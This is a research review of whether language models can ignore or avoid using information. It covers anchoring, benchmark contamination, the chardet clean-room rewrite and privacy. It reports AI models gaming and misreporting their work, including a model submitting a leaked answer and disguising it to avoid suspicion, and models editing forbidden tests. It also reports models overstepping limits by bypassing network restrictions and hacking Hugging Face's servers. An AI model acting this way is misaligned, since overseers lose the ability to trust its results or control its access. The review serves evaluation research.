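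Larger models are fairly good at ignoring numbers that have nothing to do with the question. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, told models that a slot machine had stopped on 114, then asked how much a pelican weighs. Such numbers clearly affected answers to 68% of questions for the very small Llama-3.2-1B, 13% for GPT-4o and 5% for Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model. When the number came in a relevant question, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, the figures were 37% for GPT-4o and 33% for Qwen3-235B. Huang and colleagues didn't tell the models to ignore the numbers. Telling two smaller models to think carefully didn't help.

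Irrelevant prose can be similarly harmless. In *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026), surrounding addition problems with passages of Shakespeare reduced a model's accuracy only slightly. But Shakespeare doesn't help with addition, whereas information-barrier instructions usually concern information that would help with the task.

It is unclear whether reasoning weakens anchoring. The two reasoning models in Huang and colleagues' test were the least anchored overall, but *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models and never found the reasoning version less biased. In that paper, asking the model to restate the anchor before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions, but the effect was small and not statistically significant, and one model became more anchored. If this holds up, drawing attention to a number may work better than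 telling the model to disregard it.

Newer models follow some wrong hints less often, but that doesn't show they are better at obeying a ban. Christian and Mazor, Karvonen and Marks, and Lou and Sun all used models from 2025 or earlier. In the tests of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, the closest thing to a ban was the instruction not to anchor on a previous answer.

### Model jurors and judges

The obvious way to compare models with human jurors would be to give models the murder case in which a judge excludes a wiretapped call for lack of a warrant. Telling jurors to disregard the call removed a little under half of its influence. There seems to be no published experiment that gives a model inadmissible evidence and tells it to disregard it, so there is no comparable figure for models.

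*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) describes models acting as jurors in controversial criminal cases that included emotional statements from the defendants. The models' early impressions tended to persist, and a statement could help or hurt the defendant. This persistence suggests that an instruction to ignore evidence might not work well if it comes after the evidence. However, the models were allowed to consider everything they were given, so the study did not test such an instruction.

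*Judge AI* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. The models mostly decided cases as human judges did, but legally irrelevant sympathy for a party influenced the judges and not the models. Law students also followed the law more closely than the judges did. Ignoring sympathy is an advantage if the aim is to apply rules as written, but sympathy is easier to exclude than a confession because it isn't evidence of what happened. A model that disregards the wiretapped call, by contrast, has to acquit someone it has good reason to think is guilty.

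## Can a model leave the answers to a test alone?

The answer to a test question is among the most useful information a model could be asked to ignore. A wiretapped confession only makes guilt more likely, whereas an answer key gives the correct answer. AI developers use held-out tests so that models won't have the answers, but this can fail in two ways. The answers may have been in the model's training data (contamination), or an agent may come across them while working on the test.

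An instruction not to look helps only with answers the agent has yet to see, not with those already in its weights.

### Answers in the training data

Developers try to filter test questions out of the training data, but copies remain in textbooks, papers and homework sites. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the training data contained most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a test about charts from scientific papers. It also contained so many of the images from MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with images, that Anthropic decided not to publish a score.

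To estimate how much contamination mattered for CharXiv, Anthropic rewrote 100 questions so that the answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same, for example by asking about the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. A model reciting answers should have done worse on the new versions. Mythos Preview and two competing models did better, which suggests that they were mostly reading the charts.

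The result for BrowseComp was less reassuring. This test has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and Mythos Preview got 86.9% right when it could search. Without search tools or separate reasoning, it got 24.0% right. In some of those attempts it worked through the clues at length, which isn't the same as remembering the answer. Among the shorter attempts, it got 15.1% right, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on how much the model had memorised.

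It is harder to tell whether memory affected a particular answer. In SWE-bench, models must fix bugs in real open-source programs, and the official fixes are public. On one problem, Mythos Preview devised, built and tested a solution, then seemed to recall the official fix, down to the exact helper functions. It might well have passed without the memory, but it would probably have submitted different code.

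Anthropic had another model estimate how likely it was that each solution came from memory, ignoring similarities that a competent programmer would produce anyway. It then removed every problem for which it suspected any of the compared models of recalling the solution. At its main setting, this removed 8–15% of the problems in each of three versions of SWE-bench, and Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. The ranking therefore seems sound, even if some individual solutions came from memory.

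Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, asked coding agents to rebuild three biology programs from published descriptions, without internet access. Two of the original programs have public code, which the agents might have seen in training. A Claude model read the records of all 72 runs and looked for details that weren't in the materials the agents had received. It found clear signs of recall in 7 runs and possible signs in 17 more.

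| Program | Original code | Runs with clear or possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| ProteinMPNN (2022) | Public | 17 of 24 |
| RFdiffusion3 (2025) | Public | 4 of 24 |
| An unnamed chemistry program | Not public | 3 of 24 |

The agents are unlikely to have remembered code that was never public, so the last row may reflect memories of the program's paper or mistakes by the model that read the records.

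Muthupandiyan and colleagues also compared the agents' code with the originals, counting only exact matches at least 25 tokens long (a token is a small unit of code, such as a name or a bracket). For ProteinMPNN, the matches made up an average of 6.3% of Claude Opus 5's code when it had only the paper's abstract, and at most 1.9% when it had the whole paper. The model may have relied on memory for what the abstract left out. But in the first check, signs of recall were slightly more common in runs with the whole paper (14 of 36) than in runs with only the abstract (10 of 36). The researchers call this moderate evidence that models had memorised ProteinMPNN, but they can't tell how much the memorisation helped the models.

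### Answers on the web

An agent that searches the web during a test may find the test's answers there, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp. In March 2026, a month after the release, Anthropic updated the model's *System Card* (2026) because an improved detection method had found 11 "unintended solutions" by a team of agents running the model. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions.

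The agents got 8 of the 11 right without the leaks, and the overall score fell only from 86.8% to 86.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the method also found 11 such solutions by a team of agents, but only 5 answers were still right when Anthropic reran the questions. These reruns don't correct for leaks the detection method missed, and its earlier version had missed some.

Opus 4.6 may not have broken a rule. Anthropic describes a blacklist of web pages and refers to "cheating detection", but doesn't mention an instruction to avoid published answers in its account of the test. The task was to find an answer on the web, and the model found one there. A person taking the same test would probably realise that looking up the answer key defeats the purpose, but a search agent has to open many pages to find out what is on them. Without a stated rule, the model can only be said to have done something its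 developer hadn't intended.

### An answer found by accident

An early version of Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records. A search it ran while debugging returned the answer anyway, and the model submitted that answer and widened the confidence interval (the range around its estimate) to avoid suspicion.

Anthropic looked at the model's internal activity during the episode, using two methods. One picks out patterns of activity, called features, that researchers have linked to particular concepts. The features suggested the following:

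| What the model did | Features that were active |
|---|---|
| Wrote the search | None that looked concerning |
| Saw the answer in the results | Cheating, having privileged information, a "point of no return" |
| Reasoned that it hadn't meant to see the answer | Rationalising theft, "just following orders" |
| Chose the confidence interval | Avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation |

The other method describes the activity in ordinary language, and the quotations here are its wording rather than the model's. After the answer appeared, the descriptions included "I cannot undo seeing this information" and gave the value as 0.917. When the model chose the interval, they described a plan to cheat "while maintaining plausible deniability".

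Anthropic also concludes that the model treated its own excuse as somewhat disingenuous. This conclusion is less certain than Anthropic's judgement that the search was an accident, because a feature linked to excuses for theft might be active whenever a text explains away taking something, even honestly. The evidence that the model hid what had happened comes from its written reasoning, where it discussed how to make the interval look plausible, so it doesn't depend on these methods.

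Anthropic examined only two cover-ups of this kind, neither by the final version of the model, so the episode shows what can happen after a leak but not how often it happens.

### What the model should have done

As Anthropic describes it, the instruction was about reading the records and apparently didn't cover what to do if their contents turned up by accident. Running the search was a mistake, not disobedience. But submitting the number went against the obvious purpose of the instruction, which was to get an estimate that didn't come from the records. If the model had treated the number as fair to use, it would have had no reason to disguise it.

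The model should have stopped and reported what the search had returned, so that whoever set the task could decide whether the result still mattered. The model could also have identified any estimate it made before the search, since the leak couldn't have affected that. For the same reason, the Iran-Contra prosecutors recorded what their witnesses knew before Oliver North testified.

The old session couldn't remove the search results from its context by deciding to ignore them, so the rest of the work needed to go to a person or a model session that hadn't seen the answer. A new session of the same model would do, as long as it started from the files as they were before the search and received no notes that revealed the answer. It would have the same abilities as the old session and lack only the leaked information.

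Even if the model tried to disregard the number and finish the analysis independently, the number could still affect its decision about when to stop debugging. Suppose its next result had been 0.874. Without the answer, the model might have submitted this result, but knowing that the right value was 0.917 would have given it a reason to look for another bug. A result of 0.915 would have given it a reason to stop looking. Each decision could be sensible, but the final estimate would still be closer to 0.917 than if the model hadn't known the answer.

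Submitting 0.874 on purpose wouldn't solve this, because the model can't know whether it would have stopped there without the answer. It might have found another bug and reached 0.917 legitimately. Knowing the answer makes no difference only in a task with no decisions left, such as running a finished program and copying out the result.

### Tests that contradict the task

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models coding tasks in which they could succeed only by disobeying. Programmers check their code with tests, short programs that run it and compare the results with the expected ones. The researchers took existing coding problems and changed the tests to contradict the description of what the code should do. For example, the task might be to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime.

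The models could read and edit the tests, but the researchers told them to follow the description, not to change the tests or tailor the code to them, and to stop if they found a flawed test. An honest solution would fail, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating.

On 349 problems based on SWE-bench, each with one expected result changed, the models cheated at these rates:

| Model | Cheating rate |
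|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| o3 | 39% |

In a second set of problems, where the tests contradicted each other, the Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests, which the instructions expressly forbade. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. In one case, the tests required one value to equal two different pieces of text, so GPT-5 wrote code that made the value count as equal to any text.

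In one of the less clear cases, Claude Opus 4.1 followed a faulty test and said it was keeping the program compatible with older versions. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

The models were allowed to read the tests but not to use the expected results to decide how the code should behave, so this isn't quite the same as telling a model not to look at the answers. When the tests were hidden, the cheating rate fell almost to zero, but models also got worse at the original, solvable problems. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss and stopped models from editing them, though models could still write code that treated the tested cases specially.

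Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on a set of simpler, self-contained problems with contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of them with a loose instruction and on 1% with the strictest one. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest instruction told the models both to follow the description and to pass all the tests. They couldn't do both, so a model that passed the tests was obeying one order and breaking the other. The strictest instruction told them to stop and explain the problem. GPT-5's result suggests that much of its cheating on these problems came from unclear rules.

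On the SWE-bench problems with contradictory tests, however, a strict instruction reduced GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. One reason may be that the models had no real way to stop. The instructions told them to, but the set-up kept reporting failed tests and asking for another attempt. When Zhong and colleagues let the models end the task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less, so having no way to stop doesn't fully explain the cheating.

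### Going after the answers

Some models have bypassed barriers meant to keep answers from them. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand records of Mythos Preview's training and found that the model sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that gave it a shortcut. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In a broader set of cases, which made up about 0.2% of episodes, it gained more access than it was supposed to have, sometimes to recover information deliberately hidden from it. Anthropic says prompts telling models not to do this "were not always effective".

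These rates are low, but many of the episodes may have contained nothing worth finding. On a separate set of impossible coding tasks, Mythos Preview cheated less often than any earlier Claude model, both with and without an instruction not to cheat.

In the most serious known case, OpenAI models gained access to the web during a 2026 test of their hacking abilities and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Neither an accident nor an unclear rule about test answers can explain this, since breaking into another company's servers is off limits whatever the rules of the test.

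The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked for cheating more systematically in its own hacking tests, in which models have to find hidden pieces of text. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that each task had clear rules and that all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around them. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A check that relies on models to report their own violations would therefore miss many of them.

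Cheating can also make a test almost useless as a measure of ability. The research group METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable.

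The next generation did much better on at least one test. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI adds for public use, and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But OpenAI already knew to look for this kind of misbehaviour. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

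## Can a model write an independent version of software it was trained on?

A program's source code contains thousands of decisions about design and detail, and a model told not to use the code could draw on many of them without repeating a line. This is harder to check for than the use of a leaked test answer, which may be a single number. The 2026 rewrite of chardet is the best-documented attempt to prevent such reuse.

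Chardet is a Python library that detects a text's character encoding, the scheme that determines which bytes stand for which characters. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft licence, which lets anyone change and share the program as long as modified versions keep the same licence. Dan Blanchard took over its maintenance in 2012. In 2015 Python's developers considered adding chardet to the standard library, but the licence ruled it out. According to Corbet, Blanchard wrote in 2021 that he would change the licence if he could. In early March 2026 he released version 7 under the much looser MIT licence, arguing that it was a new program, not a modified version of the old one. Claude had written the code, and the rewrite had taken five days.

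### Blanchard's instructions and Claude's memory

Blanchard told Claude to start from an empty repository (the folder that holds a project's code and history), not to look at the existing chardet code, and not to use any source code licensed under the LGPL or the related GPL. He wrote the requirements and reviewed the results. He calls this only an approximation of a clean room, because he had worked on the old code for over a decade and Claude had learned it in training.

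To find out how much Claude remembered, he had it describe chardet's design in as much detail as it could, without searching the web or running commands. Claude gave an extensive description, which included how the old program decides whether a series of bytes is possible in a given encoding. The program uses one table that sorts bytes into classes and another that gives the next state for each combination of state and class. Claude also worked through an example with two bytes that are invalid in one encoding but form the Chinese character for "you" in another.

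Blanchard compared the description with the real code and found mistakes. Claude had left out three of the old program's probers, the components that each test for particular encodings. It had also got wrong the relationships between the probers and a formula for calculating confidence that a text is in UTF-8. Some intermediate states have only numbers in the real code, but Claude gave them plausible names, such as ME_ONE and ME_TWO.

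He concludes that a model can't reliably reconstruct exact code from its training. Asking once for a description is a weak test of that, since a model may be able to continue a passage that it would not produce unprompted. Exact recall also matters less to whether a model used its knowledge of the old software than to whether it copied the code. A programmer who remembered this much about the old design could let it influence a new one without remembering a single line.

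### The files Claude opened

Claude can delegate parts of a job to subagents, which are separate sessions of the model that return their results to the main one. Blanchard later reviewed the transcripts and listed every time Claude or a subagent used or tried to use the old code.

| Date | What happened | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February | A subagent tried twice to list the files in the old chardet folder | The subagent; Blanchard refused |
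| 25 February | Claude read a file that groups encodings by era | Blanchard |
| 25 February | Claude read two files used to prepare training data for chardet's own statistical models | Blanchard |
| 26 February | Claude read the file that defines chardet's public functions, in two old versions | Claude, for a speed comparison Blanchard had requested |
| 27 February | Subagents read that file again and the whole of `universaldetector.py` | The subagents |

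On the first day, after the first refusal, the subagent tried a different command. The attempts stopped after Blanchard moved the new repository to a folder that wasn't next to the old one. Separating the repositories seems to have worked better than the instruction, though he doesn't report testing each on its own.

He chose the three files for Claude to read because he had written all or nearly all of their code, and so could license it as he liked. One of them records which languages use each encoding. He told Claude to use the data in that file but not copy the code, and Claude did carry the data over into the new program.

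The read on 27 February is the clearest violation. The subagents were working on a feature that would let version 7 accept the same settings as version 6, and they needed to know what those settings did. One looked them up in the published documentation. Another, sent to research them, read the source code on GitHub, which nobody had asked it to do. The part of its prompt that Blanchard quotes, "Research chardet 6.x compat params", doesn't mention the ban. An instruction given to one session reaches a subagent only if that session passes it on, so this subagent may never have received the ban.

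Claude then had all 567 lines of `universaldetector.py` in its context while it wrote code. Blanchard acknowledges that the file contains design patterns from Mozilla's original and that this was exactly what he had wanted to avoid. But he points out that Claude had finished the encoding detection code two days earlier. He also notes that Git, which records changes to code, attributes 510 of the lines to him and 32 to Pilgrim. The first point is stronger, because a file can't influence code that already exists. Git's count shows who last changed each line, which isn't necessarily who designed what the line does.

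Blanchard wrote in his summary that subagents read old code in three sessions despite his instructions. But his detailed log lists five sessions in which Claude or its subagents read old code, and he had asked for the files in three of them. According to the log, Claude never opened the files that do most of the detecting, such as the probers and the tables of byte states, although it had described those tables from memory. The log covers what was in Claude's context, but there is no comparable record of what a model draws from its weights.

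### The dispute over the licence

Two days after the release, Pilgrim objected. He wrote that calling it a complete rewrite was irrelevant because the maintainers had had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code", and that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights. Willison (2026) reproduces the exchange in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*.

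Blanchard conceded in his reply that there had been no separation between people who knew the old code and people who wrote the new code. He argued that separation is only a way to ensure that the new program isn't derived from the old one, and that he could show this directly by measuring how similar they are. He also wrote that he had started without access to the old source tree. Willison noticed that the published plan for the rewrite referred to one of the old files, and the transcripts later showed the rest.

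Willison quotes Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the current LGPL, as seeing no basis for concluding that version 7 had to be under the LGPL, because nobody had identified any protected material from earlier versions in it. Fontana added that he probably wouldn't have chosen the MIT licence himself. Meeker thinks Fontana is probably right about copyright, but sees the reuse of the name as a possible misstep, since Blanchard called the program independent while releasing it as the next version of chardet. Corbet likewise expects that a new library called "detectchar" would have drawn far less criticism.

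Meeker also suggests that an AI can act as a neutral party between the person who writes a specification and the developers who reimplement the program. It is hard to see a model as neutral when it can describe the old program from memory. Blanchard used Claude partly to keep his own habits out of the code, and it may have done that, but it brought its own knowledge of the same program.

### What JPlag measures

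Blanchard's main evidence was a score from JPlag, a program that universities use to catch students who copy each other's code. JPlag converts each program into a sequence of tokens that represent its structure, such as a variable assignment or the start of a function. It ignores names, comments and layout, so renaming variables doesn't change the score. It then finds runs of tokens that appear in both programs and meet a minimum length, which is 12 tokens by default for Python. The score is the share of tokens that these runs cover.

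That share depends on which program's length it is measured against. Suppose an old program has 10,000 tokens, a new one has 2,000, and they have 200 in common. The overlap is 2% of the old program and 10% of the new one. JPlag reports the larger figure as the maximum similarity, along with an average that lies between the two.

For versions 6 and 7 of chardet, the maximum was about 1.3% and the average 0.04%. Blanchard found only three matching runs, with 47 tokens in total:

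- lines that import other code
- the set-up of a command-line tool
- a list of language codes that happened to have the same structure as some unrelated settings

None of these looks like copying. The average is much less informative than the maximum here, because version 6 has about 293,000 lines, nearly all of them generated language data, and version 7 has about 4,000. In his own table, version 6 scored an average of only 3.3% against version 5.2, with a maximum of 80%, although it had kept the old detection code unchanged.

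Even a low maximum similarity is only limited evidence that the new code is independent. Corbet observes that if a model translated chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, the similarity would be low, but most people would still say the new code came from the old. JPlag looks for copied structure, so it can't detect a program that does the same things in the same way for the same reasons but with different statements.

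### Rewrites made with the original open

Moumoula and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg tested how low the scores can be when an agent has full access to the original. They gave coding agents working copies of six copyleft Python projects, including a face-swapping tool and a program that sets up private networks, and told them to rewrite each one. A fixed set of tests compared each new program's behaviour with the original's. If a test failed, the agent had to repair the code without human edits.

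In the first part, five models each rewrote the face-swapping tool under three prompts. All 15 rewrites eventually passed the tests, and the initial rewrite took a median of 18 minutes. The median similarity was 64% when the prompt asked for new names but the same layout, 51% when it asked for a different programming style, and 22% when it asked for a completely new architecture.

The second part used only the last prompt. Three models each rewrote the six projects three times, producing 54 rewrites. By average similarity, 42 of them scored under 25% and six scored under 5%. The researchers also compared rewrites of different projects with each other to measure how JPlag scores unrelated code. Those scores had a median of 3.0% and a maximum of 10.5%. Of the 54 rewrites, 22 scored 10.5% or lower against their own originals, even though the agent could read the original throughout.

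Some rewrites failed their tests, mostly for a speech program whose tests compared generated audio. But 34 of the 42 rewrites with low similarity scores passed, so low similarity wasn't just a sign of broken code.

The same agent with the same prompt could also produce very different scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the private-network program three times and scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Moumoula and colleagues found that 61% of the variation in scores came from differences between runs of the same configuration. The choice of project accounted for 14%, the choice of agent for almost nothing, and particular combinations of project and agent for the remaining 25%. Agents settled on a different architecture each time and sometimes left old files in the new program. One rewrite's score rose from 11% to 80% during repairs.

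### How much a low score is worth

These results make it possible to estimate how strongly a low score supports a claim of independence. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two explanations according to how likely each one made it:

odds after = odds before × P(low score | independent) / P(low score | original in view)

The fraction's numerator is a probability, so it can't be more than 1. If 42 of 54 rewrites made with the original in view score under 25%, the fraction for a score under 25% can't be more than 54/42, or about 1.3. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should then be at most 56% confident that the program is independent. Only six of the 54 rewrites scored under 5%, so for a score that low the limit is 54/6, or 9, and the same person could be up to 90% confident.

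Both limits are generous, because they assume that an independent program would always score that low. They also apply only if the new case resembles the study in its project, agent and prompt, and they rest on a small sample of 54 rewrites of six projects. Even if the rewrites were unrelated, the true rate of scores under 5% could plausibly be from 5% to 22%, which would put the limit between about 19 to 1 and 4.5 to 1.

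The calculation also assumes that nobody chose which score to publish. In each of the 18 combinations of project and agent, at least one of the three rewrites scored under 25%. So a developer who ran the agent three times and published the lowest score would always have got under 25% in this data, and that score would not be evidence of independence. Nothing suggests that Blanchard did this, and his transcripts show how he arrived at the version he released.

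Chardet's 1.3% is a maximum similarity, while the counts above use the average. By maximum similarity, 35 of the 54 rewrites scored under 25%, which raises the first limit from 1.3 to about 1.5. The 9 to 1 limit doesn't apply to chardet because its score is lower than any in the study, where the lowest average was 1.8%. The study therefore doesn't show how often an agent with the original in view would score that low, and it isn't known how often an independent program would either. If unrelated programs typically score around 3%, a score of 1.3% may be unusual under either explanation.

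Moumoula and colleagues consider chardet's score compatible with both. They caution that most of their projects mainly call existing machine-learning libraries, whereas chardet's value is in its own algorithms.

A larger problem is that the study compares the wrong situations to answer the question about memory. Claude mostly worked without the old code in view, but it had learned that code in training. The study includes no rewrites by agents without access to the original, and it can't separate what an agent read from what it remembered. Even if chardet's score were strong evidence that Claude hadn't copied from an open file, it wouldn't show that Claude had written what a model without that training would have written.

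Moumoula and colleagues cite work by Meeus and colleagues showing that models can reproduce the logic of code they were trained on while changing its wording, which similarity scores don't detect. They also describe an experiment in which Colombo and colleagues had GPT-4 write more than 70,000 Java methods from the names and documentation of copyleft ones. Asking the model not to copy had no reliable effect on how similar its methods were to the originals. Blanchard had expected his instructions to make copying less likely, though not impossible. His result and the GPT-4 result don't necessarily conflict, since a model has much more freedom in designing a whole program than in filling in a single method.

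### Looking for traces of the original

Since similarity scores fall so easily, Moumoula and colleagues looked for details that might survive a rewrite. One was the list of outside libraries the program imports. The other was a "fingerprint" of features such as distinctive text, unusual numbers and the names of settings.

The rewrites had much more in common with the original than unrelated projects did, but so did versions that one of the researchers wrote from a specification, without copying the original. The rewrites contained 54% of the original's imports and 48% of its fingerprint, compared with 10% and 13% for unrelated projects. The researcher wrote the new versions because any face-swapping program needs much the same libraries. They also contained 54% of the imports, and they contained 50% of a related set of fingerprint details, compared with 44% for the rewrites.

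The chance that a signal ranks a random rewrite above a random independent program is one measure of how well it separates the two groups. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Imports scored 0.45 and the fingerprint scored 0.40, but with only six independent programs, neither score was distinguishable from 0.5.

The independent programs weren't very independent, however, because their author had read all six originals, written the specifications, and added more code after seeing the first results. In the terms used for forecasting models, they are examples of simulated ignorance. Without the extra code, the rewrites of the face-swapping tool would have kept more of the fingerprint than the comparison program, instead of less. The experiment shows that a signal needs testing against programs that do the same job, but it doesn't show whether a better signal exists.

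Moumoula and colleagues suggest a reason why the rewrites sometimes kept less of the original than the comparison programs did. The agents were told to build a new architecture, so they moved away from the original's names and numbers, while the human author followed the usual conventions. An agent that picks an unusual name because the original used the obvious one is still influenced by the original, just as a test-taker who scores below chance by avoiding the right answers is still using knowledge of them.

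The same could be true of chardet. Blanchard stresses how different the new architecture is. The old program ran dozens of probers in parallel, each with its own running confidence score, while the new one passes the text through a sequence of 12 stages that rule out encodings. This difference is good evidence against copying, but weaker evidence that knowledge of the old program wasn't used, because someone who had never seen chardet might also have chosen parallel probers.

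Blanchard addresses this by comparing version 7 with encoding detectors from Google, IBM and the developer of Firefox's current one. He finds that they use similar techniques, such as checking for impossible bytes first and then comparing how often characters occur. This suggests that version 7's design is natural for the task. But these programs are also imperfect evidence of what someone unfamiliar with chardet would write, because the Firefox developer worked at Mozilla, where the original detector came from, and IBM's detector was inspired by the same Mozilla research as chardet.

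### Other projects called clean rooms

Developers have used the term "clean room" for AI projects with quite different restrictions. In Carlini's compiler project, for example, Claude had no internet access but still had the compiler code in its weights.

A more recent case is ArtCraft, a set of free programs that imitate seven of Adobe's creative applications, including Photoshop. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) reports that the developer Brandon Thomas used Claude Opus 5.5 to help build them. The makers say they worked from public specifications and from observing how Adobe's programs behave, without copying Adobe's code or artwork. For example, the image editor relies on Adobe's published description of the Photoshop file format.

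| Project | What the developers kept out | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini's C compiler | The internet | Compiler code learned in training |
| chardet 7 | Most of the old source files | The old code learned in training, several old files, and Blanchard's own knowledge |
| ArtCraft | Adobe's code and artwork, according to its makers | Public specifications, observed behaviour, and whatever Claude had learned about Adobe's programs |

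ArtCraft has the best claim to the label in that Claude is less likely to have learned the original code in training than it was with chardet or a standard compiler, because Adobe sells these programs without their source code. But nobody outside the project has established how the work was done, and in that respect its claim is the worst. Guadamuz notes that it is unclear how much of the code Claude wrote and whether the process would stand up to scrutiny.

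Withholding source code is also becoming a weaker barrier to copying. Customers who buy a program receive machine code, not the source code that programmers wrote. Turning machine code back into something readable, called decompiling, could take months or years. Guadamuz explains that language models make this much faster because they can infer what machine code does and rewrite it in another language. There is no evidence that ArtCraft's makers did this, but anyone who claims a clean-room rewrite of a commercial program now has to rule it out.

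Guadamuz also asked Claude Opus 5.5 about its abilities. It answered, in part, that it can't always tell whether code it writes resembles code from its training, so using it doesn't guarantee a clean result. Models' accounts of themselves are unreliable, but this one is consistent with the tests in which models recalled economic figures they had claimed not to know.

### What the law asks

Pilgrim objected that the people and the model behind version 7 had been exposed to the old code, whereas Fontana asked whether the new code still contained any protected part of it. Fontana's question usually decides the case in US copyright law, and *Altai* established that a court first sets aside whatever the task requires. A clean room helps a company defend itself, but the law doesn't require one.

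A model can therefore use forbidden knowledge to write a program without infringing copyright, and chardet may contain an example. A second similarity checker found that the new detector and the old `universaldetector.py` share a table of equivalent encodings. Blanchard says any such library would need these facts and that a programmer could arrive at them independently. But his log shows that the subagents extracted a table of encoding names from the old file on 27 February. If that is the same table, Claude used the old file to write the new detector. A court might well find this irrelevant because copyright doesn't protect facts, but it would matter to someone who wanted a program untouched by the old code.

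Low similarity doesn't settle the legal question either, because copyright can protect a program's structure as well as its text. Blanchard cites the German lawyer Chan-jo Jun, who argues that the comparison should focus on architecture. Jun accepts that changing the licence could be legal if the architecture is truly new.

Blanchard also relies on earlier American decisions. In *Sony v. Connectix*, an appeals court allowed a company to copy Sony's code while developing a product, because the finished product contained none of it. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court allowed Google to reuse about 11,500 lines that define how programs call parts of Java. These cases support the view that courts care more about the finished program than about what its developers saw. But neither case involved a model trained on the original, and Blanchard acknowledges that no court had ruled on an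 AI-assisted rewrite when he wrote.

The closest decision since then is *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026), which a federal appeals court issued in September. Programmers who had published code on GitHub sued the company, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex, two coding tools trained on public code. They gave examples in which Copilot had reproduced their code "essentially verbatim" without the authors' names or licence terms. The court accepted that they faced a substantial risk of harm but rejected the claim before it, which they had brought under a law against removing copyright information from a work. The court held that the tools create new works that never contained that information.

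The ruling did not establish that the tools' output is free of the original authors' rights. EFF (2025), a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, pointed out that the programmers had not claimed that the new code infringed their copyright. The judges also declined to consider whether the companies had broken the same law by removing the information from the code they used for training, because the programmers had forfeited that argument. Miller's opinion leaves two breach-of-contract claims undecided. Pilgrim would have to sue to get a ruling on chardet, and Corbet thinks a lawsuit would be expensive and uncertain.

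## Can a model keep private information from shaping its work?

In a copyright case, a court looks mostly at the finished program. Someone who has confided in an AI assistant may care about more than the finished text. Suppose a user has told an assistant about a period of depression. The user might then want any of these:

- The assistant leaves the depression out of a message to the user's landlord.
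- It doesn't bring the depression up when the user asks for a recipe.
- It criticises the user's short story as bluntly as it would anyone else's.

Non-disclosure is enough for an assistant to keep quiet in the message and the recipe. To criticize the story bluntly, it must keep the depression from influencing its feedback (non-use), because it could go easy on the story without ever mentioning the depression again.

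Tests of what assistants tell other people often rely on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. As *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) summarises it, each setting has norms about what kind of information may be shared, about whom, by whom, with whom and on what terms. Passing information on violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting where the person shared it. For example, a patient may tell a doctor about a new dose of blood-pressure medicine, and the doctor may tell a pharmacist. Including the same fact in a letter to a university's financial aid office would break those norms, even if the patient never called it a secret.

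### A fact behind a password

The easiest case is when a rule states exactly who may know the information. Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) built PasswordEval to test this case in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*. It has 500 scenarios, each with a password, a confidential fact and an instruction to reveal the fact only to users who give the password. In one scenario, the fact is the secret ingredient of a prize-winning dish. Each scenario includes one request with the right password and one without it.

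Sam and colleagues also put both requests inside a message designed to make the model break the rule. In it, they told the model to fulfil every request, denied that any password was necessary and presented the conversation as fictional. The table shows how often the models withheld the secrets from users without the password and how often they revealed them to users with the password.

| Model | Withheld correctly | Told correctly | Withheld, under pressure | Told, under pressure |
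|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 83% | 100% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 82% | 100% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 95% | 98% | 96% |
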